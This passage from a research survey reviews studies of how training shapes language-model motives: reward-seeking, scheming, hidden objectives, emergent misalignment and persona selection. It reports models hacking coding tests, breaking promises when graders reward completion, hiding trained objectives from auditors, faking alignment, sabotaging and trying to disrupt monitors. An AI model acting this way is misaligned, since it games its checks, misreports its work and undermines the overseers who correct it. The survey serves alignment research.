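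Textbook proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy also do not settle whether a trained model aims at reward, because they assume that the learner eventually tries everything. If people did that, the existence of a very rewarding drug would be enough to make everyone an addict. Turner accepted that a system could come to value reward, as some people value pleasure, but did not expect this to be its main motive.

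The strongest reply is that a language model, unlike the robot, can already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts. Its training text describes reward models, graders and fictional machines that chase points, so early in reinforcement learning it may already do some reasoning about how an answer will score, and updates can strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not spontaneously produce a system that prefers raising its reward to doing its tasks. Another reply is that a simple training algorithm can produce a network that does its own planning, which could be directed at reward.

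Reasoning about the grader also helps on every task. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if such reasoning is rare at first. As a simpler illustration, suppose a model can succeed at each kind of task through a habit specific to that task or through a general habit of working out what the grader wants. Each success doubles the influence of the general habit and of the specific habit for that task, but the general habit starts out a thousand times weaker than each specific one. After one success on each of 11 kinds of task, every specific habit has doubled once and the general habit has doubled 11 times, so it just overtakes them. These numbers are invented, and the general habit may never catch up if the specific ones soon earn full marks, because there is then nothing left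 to reinforce.

### Several motives, one training record

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) puts these possibilities into a common framework. It treats a model's behaviour as the result of many "cognitive patterns", computations that make certain actions more likely. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. A motive is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about some outcome. Describing a model this way helps predict its behaviour without assuming that the network contains anything like a wish.

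Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a reward model's score. Several motives could earn it the maximum:

- It may aim at reward itself.
- It may want something that it can get only after release, such as long-term power, and score well so that training preserves this aim. Mallen and Shlegeris call this scheming.
- It may have a mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests, copying the expected output when a test is wrong, and writing in a style that the reward model scores highly.

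Developers intend the model to be motivated to do what they ask, but this motive earns the maximum reward only if the reward is accurate. When a test is wrong, a model that solves the problem properly loses reward. The intended motive can still survive, because training seldom pushes a model to the maximum reward. Many models probably finish training without trying some of the hacks that would have earned more reward.

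Suppose that no test was wrong in 10,000 training problems, and that a reward-seeking model would have solved them all in the same way as a model with the intended motive. By Bayes' rule, the training record then doesn't change the odds between the two motives. Any reason to favour one must come from other considerations, and these conflict. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than dozens of narrow drives, but acting on narrow drives takes less reasoning. Developers also describe the intended character to the model at length, which may make the intended motive easier to learn.

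To separate the motives, Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer the model high reward for doing something harmful.

| Main motive | Ordinary task with an accurate reward | Credible offer of high reward for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Doing what developers intend | Does the task | Declines |
| Reward | Does the task | Accepts |
| Power after release | Does the task | Declines, to avoid exposing itself |
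| A mixture of narrow drives | Does the task | Depends on which drives the offer triggers |

Accepting such an offer would be good evidence that a model seeks reward, but a model that refused could be either trustworthy or scheming. If developers kept retraining until a model refused, they might remove reward-seekers and keep a model that was better at hiding its aims.

A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), points out that even clear reward hacking doesn't reveal a model's motive. A model that copies a test's expected output may be seeking reward, or may have learned only that this is how to deal with a failing test. The difference matters because a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get its score in new situations, while a model with a few learned tricks probably would not. The follow-up also acknowledges that the framework leaves out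 how a model's motives might change when it reflects on them or exchanges ideas with other models, and that this could matter more than training.

### A model built to exploit reward models

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately trained a model to do whatever it believed the reward models used in RLHF scored highly. The study therefore concerns human preferences, although it used a simulation in place of real raters.

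The researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and invented 52 flaws in reward models. According to these inventions, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it is inappropriate, and lower scores to answers that suggest seeing a doctor. The training had three steps:

1. The model trained on synthetic research abstracts, company memos, blog posts and other documents that described the flaws as real.
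2. It imitated answers that exploited 47 of the flaws. The researchers removed every example in which any of the other five could have applied.
3. It went through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had the 47 flaws and was neutral about the other five.

The model exploited the remaining five flaws much more often after the second and third steps than before, which would not be expected if it had merely learned 47 habits. One of the five was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and the model began writing such endings although no training example had rewarded them.

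The model also exploited flaws that it first encountered in the prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour text formatted as computer code. When the researchers asked about an unrelated article on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block. It followed the supposed preferences of reward models more often than those of mathematicians or academic reviewers, so it had not simply become more suggestible. Copies trained without the synthetic documents exploited the held-out flaws much less, which suggests that the generalisation depended on what the model had learned about reward models.

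The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Some teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

| Team | Access | Working time until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 hours | 31 |
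| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 hours | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found in over 14 hours | Over 70 |

The three successful teams all found the synthetic documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts they received. Team 3 found them by writing the opening of a supposedly private note for the model to continue. The continuations mentioned reward models and a fictional Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the data. Real training data is unlikely to include documents that state a hidden aim so plainly, so a real audit would probably take longer.

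The study shows that a language model can learn to pursue the approval of reward models in general. It doesn't measure how often this happens by accident, because the researchers supplied the beliefs, the examples and the matching reward. It also can't show whether the model valued high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else.

### Following the grader in a real training run

The most direct evidence about ordinary training comes from automatically graded tasks rather than human preferences. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. They measured how much the model's behaviour changed when they changed its beliefs about the grader.

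They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of synthetic documents. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. The grader and users need opposite preferences because otherwise a well-meaning model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might recognise such a prompt as a test and give the answer the testers seem to want.

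On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the copies increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law as training went on, though the rise was weaker on some sets. When the documents put two of the other authorities in conflict, their choices changed comparatively little. If later copies had simply been better at absorbing documents, they should have become more responsive to all the authorities, so the pattern fits reward-seeking better.

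A second experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

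| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended largely on what it believed was being graded. A second test, about falsifying reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

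Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, though the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 in the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

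The o3 result comes from one run of one model, and the versions tested are not the o3 that OpenAI released. How far it applies to RLHF is uncertain, because raters' tastes vary and are harder to predict than coding tests, whose checks a model can often guess exactly. Højmark and colleagues also cite some evidence from another developer, Anthropic, which found that Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of the grader and that suppressing it during training changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

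### What else a model learns from reward hacking

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might also learn to behave badly where there is nothing to cheat on. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect in 2025. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the experiment. The Anthropic researchers told a model about several hacks, through its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. One hack ends the program with a signal of success before the tests can run. Models that learned to hack then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. According to Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, these models pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious people and committed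 sabotage.

All this hacking took place on automatically checked tasks. Human preferences were used only as a remedy, in varied RLHF safety training, which was one of three measures that worked. The other two were preventing the hacks and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable.

Reward-seeking alone does not explain these results very well. A model that aimed only at reward would have no obvious reason to help a malicious stranger without being rewarded for it. The broader misbehaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment, looks more like a change in the kind of character the model plays.

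Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the effect with open models of between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters. Most learned to hack, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague for breaking financial rules in 65% of trials, yet tried to disrupt a monitoring system in only 4% and gave misaligned answers to a standard set of questions in 2.5%. They also found that a KL penalty could lead a model to hack while its chain of thought described an honest attempt at the problem. A chain of thought that never mentions the grader is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't reward-seeking. Mentioning reward isn't conclusive evidence of reward-seeking either, since "to get a high reward" can loosely mean "to do this well".

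Yudelson and Ivanov found that hacking spread even less to other kinds of misalignment. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of hackable coding tasks without telling them about the hacks. Both learned to cheat, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" first. In a new task that timed parallel calculations, one model worked out the answers before the clock started. But the researchers found almost no misalignment beyond hacking, even after the model learned to ignore added instructions that called hacking completely unacceptable.

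In a maze task, the models could also have found and exploited the file that calculated the reward, but they seldom looked for it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training had taught the models a set of tricks, with at most a mild drive to use them. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, which found a large effect in gpt-oss-120b, documents described the grader's preferences to the model, whereas the maze required models to discover them. The two results seem to conflict, but a model may follow a grader's known preferences without making much effort to discover unknown ones.

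### Teaching a model that hacking is acceptable

Inoculation prompting requires control over the prompts used in later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether developers could get the same protection in advance by changing what a model believes. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a legitimate way to help developers find flaws. They then trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that the model had to hack to pass. Like the other hacking studies, this one used automatically checked tasks.

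The documents appeared to work, since the model spoke favourably of hacking, defended that view in debates and approved of its own hacked programs. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its training runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. With inoculation prompts instead of documents, hacking models scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

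Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because they had to override an association between reward hacking and bad behaviour that the model had presumably learned from its original training data. To test this, they wrote other documents that linked reward hacking to a new trait, the tendency to judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents made such judgements noticeably more often after it learned to reward hack. Documents could therefore create a new association that affected the results of later training, even though they did not break the old one.

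The experiment used one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or better-designed collection of documents might have a larger effect. These documents also made the model somewhat more misaligned on one test before any hacking, so they may have strengthened the association they were meant to weaken.

The failure bears on Højmark and colleagues' method, which also relies on beliefs taught through synthetic documents. Højmark and colleagues measured how a model acts on such a belief straight away. Jose and Stastny's documents did change that kind of behaviour, but they failed to control what the model learned from later training. Jose and Stastny's result is therefore little reason to dismiss the large shifts in o3. It is a better reason for caution about models that show no shift, because a model can state a belief fluently without the belief having much effect on what it does.

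## The assistant as a character selected from a predictor

A base model learns to predict text that people wrote, and post-training may do little more than determine whose text it predicts. On this view, preference training shapes a character that the network plays, and any flattery of users or bluffing of raters comes from that character.

### From simulators to personas

Working out what kind of person wrote a passage helps predict how it continues, since a patient expert and an angry beginner would write different things next. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model can infer properties of a text's likely author, including beliefs and goals, and that these inferences influence what the model writes next.

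A few months earlier, the pseudonymous writer Janus had made a broader claim in the essay *Simulators*, which Lambert recounts in *What's With the Shoggoths?*. Janus described a base model as a simulator of its training text that generates characters but isn't itself any of them. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander retells an anecdote about a user who asked GPT a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a much better one. The new wording had changed the kind of text that GPT was completing. In January 2023 Alexander applied the idea to ChatGPT. He had thought that RLHF turned the simulator into something else, but now thought that ChatGPT was still a simulator, which training had restricted to one helpful, harmless and honest character.

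The blogger nostalgebraist (2025) asks in *the void* what this character is like. According to the summary in *Jan's Shortform*, the argument is that when developers first had networks predict the words of a helpful AI assistant, the training text contained no such assistants. Brief instructions and some training left most of the character undefined, and later models filled it in from what people had since written about AI. One reader, evhub, agreed with nearly all of this but doubted that discussing future alignment problems substantially affects models.

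*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues that bears on this doubt. Increasing the share of pretraining text that described AI systems behaving badly made the resulting assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. The experiment shows that such text can affect an assistant's behaviour, but it did not measure how much ordinary public discussion does so.

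Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, claim no originality for the idea, which they named and tried to state precisely. The persona selection model makes two claims:

- By learning to predict text, a network learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems.
- Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users of an AI assistant mainly interact with that character.

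Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author. Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model continued a story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. In the continuation, David gives her a lukewarm one. To write this, the network has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, but nobody would conclude that the network wants the job. They therefore think it reasonable to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and aims, even if it is a mistake to attribute them to the network.

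### A preference label as evidence about character

According to the persona selection model, the question to ask about any training example is what sort of person would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that person, including on prompts that no rater has seen.

Suppose a company gives its assistant confidential instructions, and a user asks what they are. The assistant could falsely reply "I don't know" or truthfully reply "I can't say". Both replies keep the secret, so a rater who cares only about confidentiality might reward either. Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding the false reply would produce an Assistant more willing to lie in general.

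Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. In this invented example, the Assistant has a 90% probability of being a candid character and a 10% probability of being one who lies when convenient.

| Reply or behaviour | Candid character | Liar |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 1% | 50% |
| "I can't say" | 90% | 40% |
| Falsely claims to have tested a program | 1% | 50% |

The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the candid character. The liar is 50 times as likely as the candid character to give the false reply, so rewarding that reply changes the odds to 50 to 9 in favour of the liar.

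| | Probability of the liar | False claims about testing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 6% |
| After rewarding "I don't know" | 85% | 43% |
| After rewarding "I can't say" | 5% | 3% |

In this example, a label about confidentiality changes how honest the assistant is about code. A single real label would have a far smaller effect, and no real network chooses between just two characters. The rewarded answer here is evidence about who is speaking, whereas in Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading, reward is evidence about which answer to give to one prompt. Evidence about who is speaking affects the answers to every prompt.

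The same label can fit several characters. If raters reward an answer that confirms a faulty calculation, the speaker may be a flatterer or just bad at arithmetic. A flatterer would also praise weak essays, while someone bad at arithmetic would make mistakes even when nobody wanted to hear them. Which tendency grows should depend partly on how plausible each character was before training. Marks and colleagues raise a similar worry that if assistants are trained to deny having moral status, the network might infer that the Assistant believes otherwise and is lying.

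### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The most striking evidence for the persona account is emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad behaviour spreads to unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write code with security holes that users hadn't asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. On the persona account, someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable.

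Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

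Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning. A language model graded the answers of OpenAI's o3-mini and rewarded wrong ones. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so they suspect that training drew on a representation of bad characters that the network already had. Some of the trained models' chains of thought referred to other personas, including a "bad boy" one. This experiment is their closest to RLHF, although no developer would deliberately reward bad advice.

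"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal features before and after training on bad advice. Of 2.1 million features, the one that controlled the misalignment most strongly was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other influential features were related to sarcasm.

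In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After training on just 120 examples of secure code, the GPT-4o version that had learned to write insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers. This suggests that the bad behaviour came from a switch between characters the network could already play, rather than from extensive new learning.

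The persona account might have explained the opposite result, a model that stayed friendly, just as well, because most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. But the account only requires malicious answers to become more common, and unrequested security holes are at least some evidence of malice. A prediction made before the experiment would still have been more convincing.

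The persona account explains some cases better than others. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. A shift towards a nineteenth-century speaker explains this well. But Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model somehow associated these answers with malice. An eccentric taste in music is poor evidence of malice, so the persona account needs an extra assumption to explain this result.

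### Changing what an example implies

If training examples are evidence about a character, changing their context should change what the network learns from them. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. Inoculation prompting applies the idea to language models by asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and leaving that request out of the prompts used afterwards.

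Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by training GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction to use capitals had the reverse effect.

Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that caused emergent misalignment made the trained models far less misaligned when tested without the instruction. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A control prompt that mentioned writing code but not the errors did not reduce the misalignment.

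Tan and colleagues offer a less psychological explanation. Once the prompt has made a trait likely, the model already assigns examples of it a higher probability, so training on them creates less pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. This explanation applies as easily to writing in Spanish as to malice, and it doesn't require a character. The two explanations are compatible, because expected evidence also changes a person's beliefs very little. But since inoculation can be explained without a character, its success is only modest support for the persona account in particular.

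Tan and colleagues found that a later prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model. Wichers and colleagues found in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that prompts protect better if they elicit the bad behaviour more strongly before training, which is a problem when the model refuses to misbehave on request. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its inoculation prompts often failed to elicit bad medical advice or general misalignment, perhaps because the model refused. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

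Jose and Stastny's failure to get the same protection from documents is harder to explain with the persona account. The documents presented reward hacking as legitimate, which should have made it weaker evidence of bad character. Declarative text can shape the Assistant in simpler cases. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model read many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

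### Characters inside the network

The persona account also predicts that the representations behind the Assistant's traits should exist before post-training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for them in the open model OLMo-3 7B, using 17 versions saved at different points in its text prediction training. They had each version write as a character with some trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and as one with the opposite trait. They then subtracted the network's average internal activity for the second character from its average for the first. This gave a direction, called a persona vector, and adding it to the network's activity should strengthen the trait.

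Usable vectors appeared after only 0.22% of text prediction training. Vectors from early versions of the model could still steer the finished assistant, so post-training had not replaced these representations. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers could detect emotion from internal activity as accurately in base models as in instruction-tuned ones.

Post-training did change how strongly the vectors worked. After imitation training, steering towards evil or sycophancy was at least as effective as before. DPO made it less effective, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards weakened it only slightly further. In this model, most of the suppression of these two traits therefore came from training on preferences. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed.

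Describing the assistant as a character selected from a predictor is probably too simple. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that training can make a model respond more to personas overall but less to a particular attribute. Post-training is also needed for a character to show clearly in the model's behaviour. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model whose pretraining included a persona with the desired values scored 52.1% on a test of those values at the end of pretraining, and an ordinary model scored 49.3%. That difference could easily be due to chance, and most of the gap appeared only after post-training.

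Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped where the Assistant lies among other characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and recorded each model's average internal activity for each role. In all three models, the roles differed most in how closely they resembled the Assistant. Consultants and reviewers were among the most similar to it, and bards, hermits and other theatrical or fantastical characters were among the least. The researchers defined the Assistant axis as the model's average activity when it answers normally minus its average activity across the roles.

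The researchers then used the axis to steer two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. This suggests that the Assistant grew out of helpful human characters that the base models could already play, and that post-training added other traits, such as being an AI. But the researchers had found the axis in the instruction-tuned models, so the experiment shows that the direction has a similar meaning in a base model, not that a base model contains a finished Assistant.

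Post-training seems to hold a model to this character only loosely. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis while helping with code, but moved away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. Models far from the Assistant end were more likely to comply with a harmful request in the next turn. Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by setting a minimum position on the axis and, when the network's activity fell below it, adding just enough of the Assistant direction to bring it back. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get round the model's safeguards, and did not lower scores on four tests of ability.

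Some odd behaviour also makes more sense as part of a character than as something raters rewarded. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model running a vending machine business that told a customer it would deliver products "in person", wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. They also started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about concealing a secret goal, and the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips, a cliché of stories about dangerous AI. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded either response.

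### Errors that no person would make

AI assistants also behave in ways that don't resemble any person. They have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the Rs in "strawberry", despite being good at much harder problems. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the author (the underlying network) rather than the character (the assistant). If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have intended the mistake or may not have known better, but is still writing a character in both cases. An assistant may likewise miscount letters because the underlying network can't count them.

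Self-contradiction is harder to explain by treating the assistant as a character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated that it does, said the equation was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the network had learned both that the Assistant knows arithmetic and that it says "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions. A character with such conflicting traits might behave incoherently, just as contradictory stage directions might lead an actor to give an incoherent performance.

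They treat nonsense strings that make models comply with harmful requests as another kind of fault. In their view, such a string corrupts the network's portrayal of the Assistant, much as a writer could change a character's behaviour by making the character drunk.

These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory hard to refute, because a defender can blame any inhuman behaviour on the network's imperfect portrayal of the character. The explanation for counting errors is at least testable. If a network counted letters correctly in ordinary text but not in the Assistant's answers, lack of ability could not explain the errors.

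Evidence from inside networks needs similar caution. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overcount the inherited ones. Studies have also found some features that exist only after post-training, often related to refusals or questions about the model's emotions. In one study, these features made up less than 1% of the total.

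### What might lie behind the Assistant

Even if the Assistant is a character, the network that plays it could have aims of its own. A popular image of this possibility is the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from a 1930s story by H. P. Lovecraft. Lambert traces the image to a drawing posted in December 2022, which showed RLHF as a small smiley mask on a shoggoth. Marks and colleagues describe several views of how much lies behind the mask:

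- On the simulation engine view, which they call the operating system view, the network has no aims. It produces the Assistant's behaviour much as the laws of physics produce ours, and every aim belongs to a character.
- On the router view, post-training also creates a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, and its choices can serve an aim that none of the characters has.
- On the shoggoth view, the network is an agent with alien aims. It plays the Assistant because this is useful, and might one day stop.

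They illustrate the router view with an assistant that developers train to maximise user engagement. The network could learn to try out characters on each user and keep whichever one holds the user's attention. It might give a lonely user a devoted friend and an argumentative user a provocateur. Each character might be sincere, and neither would care about engagement, but the system as a whole would pursue it, and a developer who examined only the characters' motives would miss the problem.

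A router that switches between characters could also make a system deceptive even if none of the characters lies. Suppose a network can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's "I don't know" would be honest, although the system has the information. This complicates the earlier example of confidential instructions, because rewarding a false denial need not strengthen a dishonest character.

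Marks and colleagues also consider human-like layers between the network and the Assistant. The network might simulate an actor who plays the Assistant, or generate a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt. In the second case, the Assistant would have no bad intentions to discover before the corruption began.

One way to look for aims other than the Assistant character's is to examine what Claude writes outside that role. Most of the time, it behaves like a base model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. This counts against the strongest shoggoth view, since the network showed no sign of a consistent aim when it wasn't playing the Assistant.

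A coin-flip test gave a different result. The researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide which of two tasks to give Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heads meant a simple probability problem, a kind of task the model prefers, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, so the model was continuing the user's words rather than replying as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides swapped, the model consistently leaned towards the outcome it preferred. Its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

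A pure predictor should give both outcomes of a fair coin flip equal probability, whichever one the Assistant prefers. A bias towards the Assistant's preferred outcome therefore means that post-training changed more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues show that several views are compatible with this bias. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences itself, as on the shoggoth view. It may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant wants. Or the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, which would be largely consistent with the simulation engine view. A further test could be to have the network write about a character with the opposite preferences. If its predictions still favoured the outcome the Assistant prefers, simple leakage of traits into whichever character is speaking would look less likely.

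### Whether strong reinforcement learning breaks the picture

Most of this evidence comes from brief additional training or from models whose post-training was small compared with their pretraining. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that the persona account fails when reinforcement learning is strong. Suppose a network has learned to predict rude Larry, polite Bob and clever, honest Alice. Imitation training can make it write more like Alice, but reinforcement learning favours any strategy that earns reward, even one that none of the three would use. The post's main evidence is that reasoning can become less readable under enough pressure, which wouldn't happen if training only chose between human-like characters. Its author accepts that weak reinforcement learning may look like selection, but leaves open how strong it must be before that changes.

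Marks and colleagues accept that goal-directed behaviour can arise without characters to draw on, as it did in networks that learned chess and Go entirely by reinforcement learning. They expect more post-training to create more opportunities for this. But a language model already has flexible machinery for simulating people with goals, and they think training will usually adapt that machinery rather than build something new. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates.

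How much post-training teaches from scratch is unsettled. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles during fine-tuning. They add that although post-training grew substantially in 2025, they had not found the persona account less useful for predicting how assistants behave. They work closely with such models, but they describe this impression as intuitive and give no measurements.

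In the o3 training run, the model's behaviour increasingly followed the grader, which looks like a good candidate for an aim that came from reinforcement learning. But a reward-seeking Assistant could also be a character, like a student who cares only about marks. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether the network represents this aim with features it already used for such people in ordinary text, or with features that appeared only during reinforcement learning.

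## The model as a thinker: what training does to belief, speech and reasoning

Someone who says something false may be mistaken or lying, and may not know what led them to say it. Applying these distinctions to a language model means treating it as a thinker that has beliefs, weighs reasons and says what it concludes. Preference training could change the model's beliefs, what it says or how it reasons, and "honest" means something different in each case.

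Suppose a shopping chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution:

- The chatbot may represent the television as having 8K resolution. It is then mistaken, and becoming more honest would mean getting its facts right.
- It may represent the television as lacking 8K resolution and claim the opposite. Becoming more honest would then mean saying what it believes.
- It may write out a careful comparison of the products, although the television's place at the top of the list decided the recommendation. Becoming more honest would then mean giving the reasons that led to the answer.

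### What could count as a belief

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are language models rational?* that something can carry information without knowing or believing anything, as snow does when it holds the tracks of local wildlife. They are willing to assume that a language model represents the world, but they worry that this is not enough for belief, because a belief is also supposed to be true. A false belief is defective just because it is false, but you can imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake.

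A base model's internal states only have to help it predict text. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the training text better than a true one, the false picture would fully serve that purpose. By this argument, a base model has no beliefs, even if it represents the world in detail.

RLHF could change that if raters reward truthful answers. Training would then favour internal states partly because they help the model say true things, so truth would become part of what those states are for. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge as a difficulty that raters reward what they believe to be true. But if raters reward whatever convinces them, training favours states that help the model convince people, and by the same reasoning those states would not be beliefs.

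Experiments need something measurable. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model whether a statement is the case and comparing the probabilities of the two answers:

strength of belief = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Here "yes" and "no" stand for every way of agreeing or disagreeing. If the model agrees with probability 60%, disagrees with probability 20% and otherwise avoids the question, the strength of its belief is 60/80, or 75%. They accept that this measure fails for a model that can lie, because it assumes the model's answers are sincere.

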